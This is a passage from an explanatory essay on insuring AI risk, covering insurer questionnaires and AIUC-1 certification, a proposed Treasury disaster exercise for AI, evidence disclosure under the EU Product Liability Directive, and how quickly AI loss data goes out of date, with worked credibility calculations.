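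Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to rely mainly on questionnaires, as cyber insurers do. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second login step even if it forgot to switch it on for some old accounts. More thorough checks cost money and annoy customers.

Certification could spread the cost of thorough checks, because one audit can serve many insurers. Trout and colleagues compare four sets of AI standards, and only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the paper, also publishes AIUC-1, and the other co-authors take no position on whether it is better than its rivals. AIUC-1 covers businesses that deploy agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A certificate could therefore help an insurer price coverage for a bank's chatbot, but the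 insurer would learn very little from it about the frontier developer that supplies the model.

### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Insurers have neither claims nor realistic tests for the worst AI accidents. Daniel Carpenter, writing for AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes that the federal government extend the Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise to imagined AI disasters. In one terrorism scenario, insurers had to estimate the property damage, lost business and worker injuries from a bomb that contaminated part of Atlanta.

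The exercise measures the severity of losses but not their frequency. An insurer can estimate the cost of the Atlanta bomb because it knows which buildings it covers there. If the Treasury asked about a widely used model corrupting its users' records, many insurers wouldn't know which of their customers used that model. Having to answer would give them a reason to find out, which may be the most useful part of the proposal.

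But insurers would report only their own share of the damage. The total would leave out anything a developer had agreed to pay from its own funds, unless the Treasury asked developers and their captives the same question.

### Evidence in European courts

Someone harmed by an AI product in the EU will soon have a stronger right to see the developer's records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

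That presumption would have helped the family in the Tesla case, who almost didn't get the car's recording of the crash. Under the European rule, a company that can't produce such a recording risks a finding that its product was defective. This gives AI developers a reason to keep good logs, even if they pay for all their own losses.

Outsiders will still see only a little of what is disclosed. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so the hospital supplier in the earlier example couldn't use it to claim for its lost stock records. EU countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and these should eventually show how some AI products failed. But cases that settle won't produce a judgment, and the others may take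 years.

### How quickly loss data goes out of date

By the time such a judgment appears, the developer may have replaced the model several times. If AI changes so fast that old losses can't predict new ones, outsiders might lose little when developers keep their claims files private. Trout and colleagues accept much of this argument, so they want insurers to rely on tests of the current system.

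Their index suggests how quickly the figures could become outdated. If incidents per use really fell to 0.196 of their earlier level in two years, they fell by about 56% a year, and an insurer that used last year's rate would expect more than twice this year's actual rate. Actuaries routinely correct for a steady trend like that, but they need several years of loss data to measure it.

Insurers can't correct past loss data for a sudden change in risk. Cyber insurers got little warning of ransomware from records of stolen personal data, and AI claims from 2025 could not have shown that Anthropic's Mythos model would find unknown security flaws in every major operating system in April 2026. For new abilities, testing is clearly better than waiting for claims. Schwarcz and Wolff point out, though, that many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker adapting to the latest defences. The cost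 of a failure may also change more slowly than how often failures happen, since rebuilding a deleted database costs much the same whichever model deleted it.

Fast ageing also makes a large pool more valuable. Suppose an insurer receives 200 claims a year. If claims stay useful for ten years, it will eventually have 2,000, well above the 1,082 it needs for full credibility. If they stay useful for only six months, it never has more than 100:

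one insurer: Z = √(100/1,082) = 0.30

ten such insurers together: Z = √(1,000/1,082) = 0.96

ten insurers, after self-insured companies withdraw 60% of the claims: Z = √(400/1,082) = 0.61

In the earlier example of ten firms, outsiders could regain precision by waiting three years, but waiting doesn't help here because old claims become outdated as fast as new ones arrive.

Insurers can also use old claims to check their tests of AI agents, even if those claims don't directly predict future losses. Suppose an insurer tested fifty companies' agents in 2026 and collected data on their losses in 2027. The data would come too late to price the 2026 agents, but it would show whether the agents with poor scores had caused more harm, and so how far to trust the same tests on their successors.
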